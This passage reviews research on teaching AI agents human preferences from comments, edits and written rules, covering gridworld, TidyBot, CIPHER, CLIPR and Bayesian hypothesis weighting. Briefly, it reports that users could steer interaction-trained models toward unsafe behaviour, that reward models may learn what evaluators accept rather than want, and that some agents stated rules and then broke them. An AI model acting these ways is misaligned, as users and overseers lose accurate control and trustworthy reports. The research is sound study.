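Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people, mostly university students, and assigned each of them two of four ways of giving feedback. One way was commenting, and another was the field's standard method, in which a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The researchers also simulated agents that received the true reward, either as one total for the whole route or separately for each square visited.

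| What the agent learned from | Runs | Perfect routes after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions on phrasing | 51 | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 45 | 0% |
| Comparisons between two trajectories | 56 | 0% |
| A rating in words, spread over the whole route | 41 | 0% |
| True total for the route | 50 | 0% |
| True reward for each square visited | 50 | 25.0% |

Thirteen of the 51 runs, about a quarter, produced perfect routes, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 39%. A perfect route is also a strict standard, and agents in every group improved. With instructed comments, the number of wrong steps fell to about a third of its starting value. Without instructions, comments did no better than comparisons (p = 0.55). The fourth row is a weak baseline because people were asked only how good the route was, and it left out the features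 that the sentiment regression for the shape game also used.

People received short instructions to say which steps or squares were good or bad, identifying steps by number and squares by the nearby furniture. They were not to compare the route with earlier attempts, mention the star, the yellow circle or the grey road, or spell out movements such as "go up" or "turn right".

Each ban matches something missing from the system. The model is given only the latest trajectory, so it can't interpret "go back to the previous one". It isn't given the location of the grey path, since that is what the agent is trying to learn, yet one uninstructed participant wrote, "Follow the gray path until you reach the star." The output format can label squares but not moves. Two of the three bans look avoidable, because a designer could include earlier trajectories in the prompt and, as the researchers suggest,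 extend the labels to actions. Until then, people have to learn how the system works before they can tell it what they want, which takes away some of the appeal of ordinary language.

Instructed comments averaged 17.3 words and uninstructed ones 17.5, so people put in about the same effort either way. But the instructions raised the accuracy of the labels by 19.1%, to 70.6%. Labels from comparisons were less accurate, at 63.7%, because the program has to apply one verdict to every square where the two routes differ. Instructed comments were also the only kind that produced more positive labels than negative ones, which helps a great deal here because a positive label shows where the path is, while a negative label rules out just one square.

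Different people still described the same rooms very differently. Labels from pairs of evaluators overlapped by an average of 10% without instructions and 22% with them.

### Newer models, and agreement among models

The researchers later fed the same comments to other language models.

| Model | Perfect routes, with instructions | Perfect routes, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8% | 2.2% |
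| Sonar | 15.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 25.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| o1 | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| Sonar Reasoning | 31.4% | 4.4% |

Better models helped, but the instructions helped more. The weakest model with instructed comments beat the strongest model without them. Average error also fell with better models and with instructions. Sonar Reasoning left 2.3 wrong steps out of ten with instructions and 4.5 without, while GPT-3.5 left 4.7 with instructions and 6.7 without.

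These replays are limited because, from the second round on, people were commenting on routes that GPT-4o's labels had produced. Another model's labels might have led to different routes, so a live test could come out better for the newer models. All seven models are also old by late-2026 standards. A current model might correctly interpret comments that GPT-4o misread, but it still couldn't locate a grey path that nobody had shown it.

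Agreement among models was a useful sign that a label was correct. The researchers gave the same comments to five models and counted how many produced each label. Of the labels that all five produced, 84% were right, compared with 43% of those that only one produced. The researchers suggest keeping only the labels that a majority of models agree on. One could also use the degree of agreement to set how far each label moves the beta distribution. Currently, a square's first label moves the distribution to 0.75 if the label is positive and to 0.25 if it is negative, as if every label had a 75% chance of being right. That is close to the average accuracy of 70.6% but too high for labels that only one model produced.

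### How much information a comment carries

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues argue that a comparison gives the agent at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and that a comment can contain much more. Ten moves, each up or right, allow at most 1,024 routes, and somewhat fewer where walls block the way. Four yes-or-no answers can sort these routes into at most 16 groups. If several hundred routes are equally likely, an agent that learns from four comparisons will find exactly the right one a few per cent of the time at best. The result of zero out of 56 is therefore not very surprising, and it is weak evidence of how the agent would do with more comparisons.

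Whether a comment provides more than one bit of information depends on how accurately the language model decodes it. Suppose a square is equally likely to be on or off the path before it is labelled. A label that is right 70.6% of the time then provides about 0.13 bits, so it takes eight such labels, on different squares and with independent errors, to match one comparison answered without error. At 84% accuracy, it takes three. Once a program applies "It is terrible" to the whole route, the comment provides no more information than a yes-or-no answer.

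Instructed comments gave the agent more than one bit each, since four yes-or-no answers could not produce a 25.5% success rate on several hundred equally likely routes. Uninstructed comments were just as long and probably just as informative to a human reader who could see the screen, but the agent got no more information from them than from comparisons.

The study also counted rounds of feedback rather than minutes. In the time it takes to write one 17-word comment, a person could probably choose the better of two routes several times. Counting rounds makes sense for an owner who can stand only a few interruptions, but not for paid annotators.

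### Places the agent has not been

After a single comment, the error fell by 42%, which was better than the agent did with the true reward for each square. A comment can help more because the true reward covers only squares the agent has visited. In the worked example, the agent would learn from the true reward that a4 is wrong, but b3 would stay at 0.5 along with every other unvisited square. The evaluator can see the whole path and point to b3.

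The advantage of instructed comments is temporary. The agent with the true reward never receives a wrong label, and as it tries more routes it has fewer squares left to discover. By the fourth round it had slightly fewer wrong steps on average than the agent with instructed comments, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The early advantage also depends on the evaluator knowing where the agent should go, because someone who can only recognise a bad route can't direct the agent to a better one.

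### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

Two further tests involved too many situations for a table with one entry per situation, so the researchers trained a small neural network on the labels instead. One of the researchers wrote all the comments in both tests, so the tests are demonstrations more than evidence of how well the method would work for ordinary users.

In the first, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach a target. The researchers added coloured circles and a frame counter to the video so the evaluator could write "Go to the left of the blue circle" or criticise frames 4 to 8. They removed the target's position from the language model's input. When the model returned only part of a situation, such as a fingertip position without joint angles, the program filled in the rest at random from observed situations. Ten comments raised the agent's reward by 40%, averaged over three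 targets. After ten comparisons, the reward model still gave high scores to large areas away from the target, and the agent at first kept folding its arm. The true reward worked better than either comments or comparisons.

In the second, the agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front face showed an orange X. An agent trained on the true reward, which gave two points for each correct orange square, got stuck with three of the five squares right. The agent trained on ten comments completed the X. All ten comments stated the goal outright, in words such as "The goal is to have an orange X". The result is impressive as a demonstration of turning a stated goal into a reward function, but it hardly tests whether the system can infer an unstated goal.

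On a second pattern, the Italian flag, the agent scored nearly twice as high with five comments as with five comparisons, but its score then levelled off at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suspect that the result already looked good enough to the evaluator. If so, the reward model learned what the evaluator would accept, which may not be what they most wanted.

### From squares to sentences

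The researchers say a next step is to train language models with comments such as "too formal" or "the third paragraph is confusing". *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test, and applies the same design to summaries, computer code and answers to questions. Here the "situations" are *tokens*, the words or pieces of words from which a language model builds its text. GPT-4o writes a critique of a text and lists the text's good and poor phrases. Each token in a good phrase gets +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1 and the rest get 0. A smaller model learns to produce such critiques and labels, and its labels then serve as the reward for training a third model.

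On programming problems, the trained model solved 66.1% on average, compared with 62.5% for a model trained with one score per answer. Accurate labels mattered here too. When GPT-4o labelled phrases without reasoning first, the trained model solved only 59.2%, below the 61.1% it solved before training. On summaries, labelling about 70% of the tokens instead of a few chosen phrases made the results much worse, because many of the extra labels fell on unimportant words.

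Wang and colleagues also tried human critiques of the summaries, and these worked about as well as GPT-4o's. Their other experiments used only GPT-4o's critiques, so the reward reflects a general standard of good writing or good code rather than a particular person's taste.

Two of the researchers behind the gridworld study, Krause and Ramponi, have since helped develop a method without labels or a separate reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, object that such intermediate steps bring in extra assumptions from outside the conversation. Their method calculates how the user's next message changes the probability of each token in the answer the model has just given:

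A = log( p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation) )

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the model would be much less likely to continue after "Yes". If the probability of the next token falls from 0.20 to 0.02, A is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. For a token that becomes more probable, A is positive. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, A stays close to zero.

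With simulated users who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the preference, the model's behaviour reversed too. The language model still interprets the user's responses, though, and a misreading directly changes its own weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a harmless preference from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Researchers can inspect the numbers for each token, but they no longer have a separate reward model to examine before training begins.

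The closest recent robotics work with human participants changes the features rather than the labels. In the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people watched a simulated robot arm alongside the trajectory it should have followed, and corrected it in their own words. The method kept performing well after it had learned the reward, while the alternatives got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. As on the grid, participants described a goal that the experimenters had supplied.

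### What a label leaves out

The gridworld system inferred a target path, which is a preference only in the narrowest sense, and an assigned one. Its table of squares is also useless in another house, because it records that b3 is good but not why. The neural networks in the other two tests can score unlabelled situations, but only through whatever pattern they find in the labels. Each environment needed its own hand-written prompt, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compare writing these prompts to writing a reward function by hand, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also has no formal guarantee of performance, so users have no way to know how many comments will be enough.

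*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) keeps more of a person's reason by letting them explain their choice between two trajectories. One participant preferred a robot that "moved at a slower pace" and came less close to hitting people. The language model labelled both a large distance from humans and a low speed as good. A program then found the part of the preferred trajectory where the distance was greatest and the part where the speed was lowest, and rewarded both. But someone still has to list the features in advance, and the result is again a reward model that returns a number. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) argues that a single number can't preserve the distinctions between kinds of behaviour that a label in words can.

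In the kitchen robot example, the gridworld method would lose the owner's reason for objecting. It would turn "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" into a row of zeros on the kitchen squares, whether the owner worries about dirt or dislikes the camera. The robot would then stay out of the kitchen at midnight in either case, although only the owner who worries about dirt minds it being there.

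## Using a language model to write down what the person values

A sentence can state the owner's reason for objecting, which a row of zeros on the kitchen squares can't. Many methods therefore have the language model write its conclusion as text, such as "prefers cold drinks, no caffeine after lunch", and give that text to the agent whenever it has to choose. A written rule also covers cases nobody has labelled, so an agent that has never come across iced barley tea can still work out that it fits.

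### From remarks to a rule

Suppose the household robot has collected four pairs of actions and responses.

| What the robot did | What the owner said |
|---|---|
| Charged in the kitchen while the owner cooked | "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." |
| Charged in the kitchen overnight | "Good, you're full." |
| Parked by the sofa while the owner read | "Can't you wait somewhere else?" |
| Vacuumed the bedroom while the owner was out | "Lovely, thanks." |

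The language model receives all four pairs and a request for the standard that explains them. A good answer would be "Stay out of rooms the owner is using. Empty rooms are fine at any hour. The reason is unknown." A bad answer would be "Don't charge in the kitchen during cooking, and don't park by the sofa during reading," which fits every remark but doesn't help when the owner is in the study. "The owner values privacy" would also be a bad answer, because the remarks fit both a dislike of the camera and a dislike of the motor's noise.

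With hundreds of remarks, the model produces many overlapping rules, which a program has to merge and prune. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for this. The procedure takes pairs of texts, each marked to show which text an annotator preferred, and produces a short list of principles called a "constitution".

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
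2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, voting for one text or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the annotators' choices, along with those that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs.

The 10% threshold removes principles that are about a single case. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a principle that favours answers about the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. It also notes that the random choice can keep a poor principle and discard a better one from the same group.

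People give one-off orders and change their minds, so a stored rule needs more than its text. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each conclusion with its evidence, scope and status. An order for oat milk can have the scope "this delivery only", so it won't affect next week's shopping. If the user withdraws a preference, the status changes to "retracted" and the record stays. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) likewise starts from a rule that keeps a contradicted entry, marks it as deprecated and adds the reason.

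The system also has to identify which remarks contain a preference. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one prompt to do this and another to check whether the remark signals a change of mind. "I like X when tired" doesn't count as a change because it adds a condition to what the system has already recorded.

A program uses the rules by putting them in the language model's prompt with the new request and the possible actions. Lu and colleagues include only the records that matter for the request, so the prompt mentions an interest in gardening when the user wants a weekend activity but not when they want a train ticket.

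### Sorted laundry and edited emails

Early systems wrote rules from evidence that didn't include remarks about an agent's actions. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova et al., 2023) describes a robot that tidies a room to one person's taste. The person lists a few placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model (a version of GPT-3) summarises the list as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then uses only that rule to decide where new objects go.

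The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios.

| What the model had to go on | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.6% |
| The example placements | 78.5% |
| A rule it wrote from the examples | 91.2% |
| A rule a human wrote from the examples | 97.5% |

A summary can't contain more information about the person than the examples it came from, but it helped here because the model was better at applying a rule than at generalising from a list. With human-written rules, only 2.5% of placements were wrong, so most of the model's errors came from writing the rule rather than applying it. An older version of GPT-3 placed only 75.7% of objects correctly, and Wu and colleagues found that older models more often just listed the objects they had seen.

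A real robot put 85.0% of objects in the right place, and the failures came from errors in seeing and handling objects, not from the rules. In a separate study, 40 people compared the rules' placements with those of a program that put each new object with the most similar example. They preferred the rules' placements 46.9% of the time and the other program's 19.1%, with the rest tied. They judged how well the placements fit preferences supplied by the researchers, not their own.

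In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used people's edits to drafts as evidence of their preferences. An edit shows the text the user wanted but not the reason, which the language model has to infer. A user who cuts the first paragraph of an email may want shorter emails, or may just find that opening too stiff for a friend.

For each new document, a method called CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines the preferences it inferred from them, and uses the result to write a draft. If the user makes substantial edits, the language model writes a new description of the preference behind them. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft, because a model asked to explain the lack of edits would wrongly conclude that the user had no preference.

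GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 documents per task. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document; for example, it preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails to friends. The measure was the total number of small text changes this user made.

| Method | Changes to summaries | Changes to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
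| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single description for all summaries was worse than no learning, which shows that a rule can make results worse when it isn't limited to the cases it fits.

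Gao and colleagues also checked whether each description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to those for other kinds of document. For summaries, the description was closest to the correct preference about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. For emails, the version of CIPHER whose drafts needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions, which were closest to the correct preference 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A description can apparently improve the drafts without describing the preference well, although the results varied a lot between runs and the measure of closeness was crude.

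When three people edited drafts to fit a given preference, they left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of drafts written with the true preference.

### Asking first, then guarding the rules

CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, starts with about ten sample requests with possible actions but no correct answers. The language model looks for differences between the actions, such as hot or cold, that the user hasn't yet commented on, and asks about them. It writes a numbered list of rules after ten exchanges, or sooner if it judges that it has enough information.

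Most of CLIPR's initial evidence is therefore answers to questions. Responses to actions come later, when the user accepts a decision or names a better one. A part of the program called the critic follows the share of accepted decisions in each batch and steps in after an unusual drop:

intervene if μ − a > 1.5 × σ

Here a is the accuracy of the latest batch, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all batches so far. With batches at 80%, 90%, 80%, 90% and then 50%, the mean is 78% and the standard deviation is about 15 points. The last batch is 28 points below the mean, which exceeds the limit of 22, so the critic looks into the failures and may ask the user a question. The critic always steps in after the first batch, but after that it responds only to drops, so an agent that is right exactly half the time in every batch would never trigger it again.

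If the answer leads to new rules, CLIPR tests them on decisions made under the current rules and rejects the new ones if they would have made those decisions less accurate. This check protects against a confused answer, but it can't detect errors the new rules would cause in situations that haven't come up recently.

The researchers tested CLIPR on three datasets with four language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the user's preference, with the standard deviation across models.

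| Method | Kitchen requests (AmbiK) | Putting objects away (Housekeep) | Fetching objects (Mobile Manipulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3 ± 8.9 | 47.8 ± 15.3 | 67.1 ± 6.8 |
| Examples with correct answers | 82.8 ± 14.1 | 38.1 ± 6.9 | 27.4 ± 5.4 |
| TidyBot | 75.3 ± 11.2 | 35.5 ± 6.4 | 31.0 ± 1.9 |
| CIPHER, better version | 72.8 ± 6.3 | 44.4 ± 7.9 | 57.7 ± 4.5 |
| GATE (questions, but no written rules) | 64.0 ± 9.7 | 33.8 ± 4.1 | 60.3 ± 10.2 |
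| No information about the user | 50.3 ± 2.1 | 28.0 ± 2.7 | 30.8 ± 10.9 |

CLIPR's lead over the next-best method is negligible on the kitchen requests, and on Housekeep it is small compared with the spread. The comparison with GATE is more informative, because GATE also questions the user but gives the model the raw transcript. Writing rules added 19 points over GATE on the kitchen requests and 7 on fetching objects. In the fetching task, most of the gain over having no information came from questioning the user. The preferences in that task were arbitrary rankings, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite, which no general standard could have predicted.

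These tests used simulated users. The researchers built one preference profile for each dataset, and a program accepted or rejected each decision according to that profile. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questions and was instructed never to invent a preference. As in the flight game, the preferences were assigned and never changed.

When CLIPR started with no rules, or with rules opposite to what the user wanted, its feedback loop raised accuracy significantly on all three datasets. When the simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, the gate let through 8 of 33 proposed changes, and accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than without it. Rules written by one language model often worked for another, and sometimes worked better than the second model's own, though this varied by dataset and by pair of models.

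Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on kitchen decisions, using the same preference profile for all three. On familiar kinds of decision, CLIPR scored 84.0%, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On unfamiliar ones, CLIPR scored 87.3%, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE wasn't significant. Participants said CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating, and 96.7% agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately.

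The score of 87.3% on unfamiliar decisions is weaker evidence about the rules than it seems. In tests with a simulated user, language models that knew nothing about the preferences got 78.7% of those decisions right. CLIPR scored about ten points higher with the simulated user than with people, on both kinds of decision.

### How much of a person's judgment fits in a short text

The preferences in these tests could usually be written as short rules because the researchers had generated them that way. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used real judgments, which are a harder test. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, they had a language model read some of a rater's past ratings and describe the values behind them. A second model, trained for the task, then predicted the rater's other ratings from the description.

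They measured how much the description reduced the prediction error, compared with how much the original ratings reduced it:

share preserved = (L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_ratings)

L is the average error of the predictions, with confident mistakes counting more, and L₀ is the error with no information about the rater. Suppose L₀ is 0.90, and the error is 0.70 with the original ratings and 0.75 with the profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile preserves 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%, of the useful information.

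With profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share was over 70% on all four large datasets, which covered US political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. The formula counts only what the second model could get out of the original ratings, and those ratings don't predict everything, so a 70% share doesn't mean that a profile reproduces 70% of someone's judgments.

The result for moral judgments also needs careful interpretation, because the "raters" in that dataset were individual values, rights and duties, each treated as if it were a person. It shows that text can capture how a single value applies to many cases, which is easier than capturing how one person balances several values.

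Some of what a profile captures is fairly generic. Assigning each rater to one of eight shared profiles predicted their ratings for political opinions and toxic language about as well as giving each rater their own profile. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, where people's differences may be more individual.

The original ratings still predicted better than the profiles, whereas in TidyBot the summary predicted better than the examples. This is probably because Sorensen and colleagues trained their second model to use raw ratings, while Wu and colleagues used an untrained model that handled raw examples badly. Most of TidyBot's placements also did follow a short rule. So it makes sense to keep the original remarks even after summarizing them well.

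Findeis and colleagues tested how well a model can reproduce people's choices by following a constitution. To check that the model was using the constitution's principles and not its default preferences, they reversed every choice in a set of human judgments. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With one written from 65 examples, it matched 66% of new reversed choices. They call the constitution a "lossy" compression and point out that quite different constitutions can explain the same choices.

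Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, repeated the exercise with six language models and three datasets, but without reversing the preferences. The constitutions reproduced 64.5% of new choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. These datasets combine the choices of many people who disagree with one another, so a single constitution couldn't match all their choices even if each person's values were known perfectly.

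The annotators also gave no reasons, so the model generated every explanation itself. Remarks often include reasons, but none of these experiments tested how much those reasons help.

### Inferring values from other values

Most situations will never come up in a person's remarks, however many they make. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that we can often infer a person's value from their other values. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He doesn't need to see how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, because a scorpion threatens things almost everyone values, such as their health.

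His argument rests on the claim that we value many things because we believe they lead to something else we value. Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. If we know that she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine works, we can predict that she will want the vaccine. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes, as far as the person believes, to the expected value of another outcome x.

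We can test this on the robot's owner. Suppose later remarks show that the owner objects to the camera, because they don't want strangers to see inside their home. The robot's maker now offers to store a map of the home online, which would improve navigation. The owner has never mentioned maps. Let a stranger seeing the home be worth −50 to them and better navigation +3. If they believe that storing the map online would raise the chance of a stranger seeing it from 1% to 21%, then

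V(online map) = 3 + (−50 × 0.21) − (−50 × 0.01) = −7

and the robot should decline. If they believe the map would be completely secure, the chance stays at 1%, V is +3, and the robot should accept. The same value leads to opposite preferences, so the inference also needs the owner's beliefs. Remarks about the robot's actions may not reveal them.

The owner's beliefs may also be false. If they wrongly think the map is secure, the formula predicts they would accept an offer they would refuse if they knew it wasn't. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem using the example of a smoker who believes smoking is harmless, and leaves open which preference an AI system should serve.

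Working backwards from an action to a value is less reliable. Miriam's vaccination suggests that she wants to avoid the flu, but her employer may have required it. The method also can't derive what people value for its own sake. If the owner treasures a chipped mug, the robot could perhaps guess a reason, such as a memory of a grandparent, but it would need evidence about this owner to know whether the guess was right.

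The paper is a theoretical argument with no experiments, and it proposes networks of cause and effect rather than written rules. But it gives a good reason to write rules with a "because". A sentence can record that Miriam wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu, which numbers assigned to outcomes can't. Similarly, the robot can learn something about maps from "stay out of rooms in use because of the camera" that it couldn't learn from the rule without the reason.

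### Written rules compared with numerical rewards

The main advantage of a written rule is that the person can read and correct it. In one conversation from the CLIPR study, the user asked for no caffeine after 2 p.m., but the resulting rule was no caffeine "after lunch". Someone who eats at noon could spot and fix that mistake in seconds. Missing rules are harder to notice, so the 96.7% who approved of CLIPR's rules may have overlooked some gaps.

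Written rules are vague about trade-offs. In an example prompt for CLIPR, a user asks for a drink at 3 p.m. The user's rules call for cold drinks, no caffeine after lunch and nothing heavily sweetened. The options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. All three normally contain caffeine, so none satisfies the rules. In the example, the model picks the iced tea and calls it "non-caffeinated style".

A reward function would have to weigh these preferences against each other. With invented weights of +2 for cold, −3 for caffeine and −1 for heavy sweetening, coffee scores −3, iced tea −1 and cola −2. Iced tea scores highest of the three, but bringing nothing scores 0, so perhaps the robot should ask whether the user would like water. The weights make the trade-off explicit, but their accuracy depends on the evidence for them, and few people could say whether their weight on caffeine is −3 or −1.

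When the principles conflict or don't quite fit, the language model uses its own judgment. Clifford and colleagues measured the effect by applying the same principles in two ways. Either a language model read the whole list and chose a text, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of choices. The language model was more accurate, at 64.5% compared with 60.7%, but some of that accuracy may have come from its own preferences rather than the principles.

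Agreement rose to 78% after a model rewrote weak principles using cases where they had failed, and the simple vote was then nearly as accurate as the language model. Voting is also easy to check, because anyone can see which principles determined the result.

Different models also interpret the same words differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which text it favoured 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for the same model run twice. If an owner moves their rules to a new robot, some of the rules will probably work differently.

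A stored rule may also fail to affect what the agent does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases of people correcting coding agents, with remarks such as "clean temporary files before finishing". They then gave six language models new tasks where the same preferences applied.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
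| Only the relevant written rules | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit checks on the work | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. Leaving out the irrelevant rules didn't help, so a cluttered prompt was probably not the main problem. The weak step here was following the rules, whereas in TidyBot it was writing them. *AdaMem* (2026) tests the two steps separately because fixing a wrong rule takes more evidence from the user, while fixing an ignored one takes better enforcement.

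In other systems, the text clearly affects the output. Sorensen and colleagues took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and asked a language model which prediction belonged to which profile. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For example, a profile that put the collective good first led to the prediction that the person would judge refusing a vaccine immoral. These pairs were the easiest to tell apart, but the predictions still differed in the way the text would suggest.

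Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, turns each correction into a rule with a scope and, where possible, a check that runs while the agent works. If a check finds a violation, the agent has to revise its work. In tests with simulated users, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol broke 39% of the applicable preferences on one set of tasks with TellOnce and 82% with the best rival memory system. They completed the tasks about equally well with either system.

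## Keeping several explanations open and choosing what to ask next

A written rule usually records one explanation of what a person said, even when the evidence fits several. Suppose the kitchen robot has heard only "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen". It assigns a 40% probability to the person disliking its camera, 30% to them wanting a clear floor while cooking, 20% to them wanting to keep dirt away from food, and 10% to them needing the socket. If it stores only the most likely explanation, it will recharge in the kitchen at midnight, because nobody is there to be filmed.

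Charging there is a bad choice if a mistake would do enough harm. Suppose it is worth +1 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 if the owner worries about dirt. The expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the robot should charge somewhere else, or ask. A robot that kept only its best guess can't do this calculation, because it no longer has the 20% probability that the owner worries about dirt.

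### Weighing hypotheses against a remark

The alternative is to keep several written hypotheses, give each a weight, and update the weights with Bayes' rule after every response:

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × p(u | h, a)

h is a hypothesis about the person, a is what the agent did, and u is what the person said about it. The last term is the likelihood of that response if h is true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program divides each result by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

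Suppose the robot next waits by the sofa while the owner reads, and the owner says, "Can't you wait somewhere else?" For illustration, let's say an owner who dislikes the camera would say something like this 40% of the time, and each of the other three kinds of owner would do so 5% of the time.

| What the owner may care about | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
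| Not having a camera around | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 84% |
| A clear floor while cooking | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 8% |
| Keeping dirt away from food | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 5% |
| A free kitchen socket | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 3% |

A remark about the sofa made it less likely that the owner is worried about dirt. The expected value of charging in the kitchen at midnight is now about +0.4, so charging there has become sensible.

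The rule can only move weight among the hypotheses already on the list, just as the shape game was limited to its fixed features. A system therefore also needs a way to add new hypotheses, such as that the person dislikes the motor's noise.

### Where the probabilities come from

The hard part is estimating the likelihood. FlightPref had to train a model on thousands of remarks to do this. A general language model can estimate the likelihood for any hypothesis stated in words, and there are several ways to obtain that estimate.

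The simplest way to capture the model's uncertainty is to ask it for a probability. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 state the probability that a user would answer "yes" to a new question. In pilot tests that asked only for "yes" or "no", the model sometimes gave the same answer for the entire test set.

A program can also read the probabilities the model calculates for its next token, for example for "respectful" and "disrespectful". This works well when the possible responses form a short list. Free remarks are harder to handle because the probability of any exact sentence is tiny under every hypothesis, and it depends on length and phrasing as well as on what the person wants. Only the ratio of the sentence's probabilities under different hypotheses matters, but this means dividing one very small number by another.

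Whichever way the numbers are produced, they may be badly *calibrated*. A model is well calibrated if the things it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration errors compound because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds with each new remark. Suppose each remark really favours the camera hypothesis over one rival by 3 to 2, but the model's estimate is 9 to 1. After three such remarks, starting from even odds, the probability of the camera hypothesis should be 77%, but the program will compute 99.9%, which leaves it no reason to ask anything more.

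Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *BED-LLM*. When asked to list their current hypotheses, models put nearly all their probability on a few candidates. Even GPT-4o regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew longer. Sampling a hypothesis and then an answer also gives different joint probabilities from sampling an answer and then a hypothesis, which can't happen if the probabilities come from one consistent set of beliefs.

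Their remedy is to rely less on the model. It proposes a varied batch of hypotheses, and a program discards any under which an earlier answer would have been too unlikely. The remaining hypotheses all get equal weight. This suits a guessing game, where an answer can rule out a candidate, better than it suits the sofa remark, which made some explanations less likely without eliminating any.

### Five hypotheses about a chatbot user

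*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps graded weights on its hypotheses over many conversations. The user writes to a chatbot, sees several candidate replies and picks one. The system holds five hypotheses about what the user wants, which GPT-5 writes in plain words. For someone who enjoyed the gunplay in Counter-Strike but not playing in a team, the hypotheses included a preference for skill-based solo modes and one for strong anti-cheat measures.

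After each choice, the system goes through five steps.

1. **Filter.** The language model votes five times on whether the choice reveals a preference at all. On one dataset, this step skipped 49% of turns, many of them greetings or cases where one reply was simply better.
2. **Revise.** The model adjusts each hypothesis to the new evidence, or replaces it.
3. **Score.** For each hypothesis, the model scores how useful every candidate reply would be to a user of that kind.
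4. **Reweight.** A program puts the scores into the exponential choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning. The result is the probability of the choice the user made, and it multiplies the old weight.
5. **Resample.** When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones. It then merges near-duplicates and has the model fill the empty places with preferences of a kind not yet on the list.

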